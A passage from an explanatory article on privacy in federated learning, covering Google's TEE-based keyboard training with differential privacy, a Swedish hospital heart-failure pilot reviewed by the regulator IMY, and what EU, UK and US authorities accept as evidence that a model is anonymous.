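Google then compared the two models on real phones, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of suggested words that people changed were about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Google also claims better accuracy in its summary, but this test shows about equal performance at a smaller privacy budget. The case for better accuracy is based on the lower noise at a given budget.

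The comparison also does not measure how much differential privacy reduces performance, because both models contain noise. Google tried only one configuration per model, and the largest model it had trained this way had 10 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can now read the training program, rebuild the server software from its published source code and compare the fingerprints, even without owning a participating phone. Experts can check that the program clips each contribution and adds the stated noise, which nobody outside Google could do before. Some inputs stay private, including settings that Google loads while the program runs and optional processing of each user's data, so an auditor must use the public program to check that these cannot weaken the guarantee. Publication helps only if an expert reads the code, because a program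 that clips the wrong quantity can look reasonable.

Google never receives a gradient here, so gradient inversion by the operator is no longer the relevant threat, even if the model has a wide hidden dimension or a bias in its final layer. A malicious operator could still supply bad starting weights where the program lets it load them, but the differential privacy proof holds for any weights. Under the proof, information can leak only through the released models, and the privacy budget bounds that leak whatever their architecture.

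The hardware has its own weaknesses. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier Google system that uses the same key service to compile usage statistics. They assume that the hardware maker does not collude with the operator. The system does not protect against side channels, which are indirect signals such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a computation takes or its pattern of memory reads. Outsiders also cannot verify that the system deletes keys on schedule, because the TEEs have no fully trusted clock.

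An attacker who breaks a trusted execution environment during training gets the text itself. This is worse than a failure in the first system, where an attacker who defeated secure aggregation still had to reconstruct the text from gradients. Google has replaced a leak that researchers could study mathematically with one that depends on the security of AMD and Intel processors. That is probably an improvement against a curious operator, who would have to break the hardware, but less clearly so against a state with access to the manufacturer.

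### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Hospitals usually have no such infrastructure. In 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden wanted to use federated learning to train a joint model that predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised the project in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator helps participants interpret the law. IMY published its findings in the final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

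The hospitals told IMY that the weights might "remember" patient data. The report describes two attacks one hospital could carry out against the other. In a membership inference attack, the attacking hospital feeds real and invented records into the shared model and trains a second model to tell them apart using the outputs. It then tests other plausible records, such as that of a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB, and removes its own patients from the matches. In a model inversion attack, it starts with a random record and changes the values until the predicted risk approaches 100%.

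The hospitals estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks. IMY calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome" in its English summary. IMY concluded that the hospitals would be disclosing patient data to each other, which requires a legal basis. Patient data are normally secret in Sweden, and IMY did not examine whether any exception applied.

The technical evidence for this conclusion is thin. The project used no real patient data, and the report describes the attacks without measuring how well they work. The account of model inversion is also doubtful. A good model assigns a high risk to any very ill patient, so a high predicted risk does not show that the patient's record was in the training data.

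But the concern was reasonable, and having only two hospitals increased the risk. Each could calculate the other's weights exactly from the average and its own weights, even under secure aggregation.

Valadi and colleagues, one of whom works at AI Sweden, use this case to argue that poor risk assessment can stop useful work. They write that the project was not extended as a result of the finding, despite its clear potential to improve care. However, IMY did not prohibit the project. Its report limits the conclusion to this case and explicitly leaves room for other forms of federated learning.

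They also attribute the regulator's concern to gradient inversion, but the report names membership inference and model inversion. Their experiments tested whether a server can rebuild photographs from updates, which is weak evidence about whether a hospital can recognise a patient in a table of ages and lengths of stay. The study of tabular records by Nilsson and colleagues is much more relevant.

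IMY listed several risk-reducing measures that the pilot did not investigate. They include limiting the model's complexity and the amount of training, which is a structural defence, and using differential privacy. AI Sweden wrote in 2025 that the LeakPro project had followed the sandbox.

### What regulators accept as evidence

The European Data Protection Board brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Its Opinion 28/2024 explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside that law (EDPB, 2024). The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining such data by querying it, must be insignificant "for any data subject". Authorities must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the state of technology.

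Because the standard covers "any data subject", a structural defence with a low average SSIM or a low average rate of membership inference does not meet it if one unusual patient remains exposed. Aerni and colleagues tested the most vulnerable records for the same reason.

The EDPB also says that successful tests against well-known, current attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It considers the scope, frequency and quality of the tests, as well as the kinds of attack they cover, which include reconstruction, membership inference and model inversion. A developer who showed only that gradient inversion fails would leave most of these attacks unaddressed.

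Architecture can still contribute to a developer's case. Authorities should consider the model, the training procedure, and whether developers used regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data. The documents they may ask for include a theoretical analysis of resistance to attack and the ratio of training data to parameters. The passage on regularisation also introduces differential privacy, with the word "crucially". But the EDPB states that the presence or absence of any listed element is not conclusive. A developer therefore cannot rely on architecture alone, or on simply claiming to use differential privacy. The opinion sets no maximum epsilon.

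The opinion concerns models, but a client's update in FedAvg is itself a model, trained only on that client's data. In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection agency say that developers should not assume that updates are anonymous, and must assess the question case by case when they design the system. They add that reconstructing the original data from gradients and weights "in most cases may not be possible", and that success depends on the set-up.

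Valadi and colleagues found something close to this, so structural evidence has a legitimate place in a risk assessment. It does not justify a general exemption, because the supervisor asks whether information about an individual can be extracted, and an attacker may learn a person's diagnosis or membership in the training data without reconstructing any records.

British guidance is similar. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) gives the regulator's view that developers should assess what an attacker could learn from gradients, from changes in the model over time and from a single client's update, and whether an attacker could manipulate the model. Most of the architecture experiments address only the case of a single update and an honest server. The guidance suggests combining federated learning with differential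 privacy, because the finished model can still reveal data that were kept local.

The contents list of *SOU 2026:44* (2026), an official Swedish Government inquiry, places differential privacy under techniques for removing identities and federated learning under techniques for minimising data. The distinction is useful because moving less data is not the same as making people unidentifiable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-226, finished in 2025, is a guide to evaluating claims of differential privacy. It helps a buyer question a system's epsilon but offers no way to certify a system without one. A hospital that relies on its model's architecture for privacy has no comparable guide. It has to support its case to the regulator by running its own attacks on the model, and do so again when better attacks appear.
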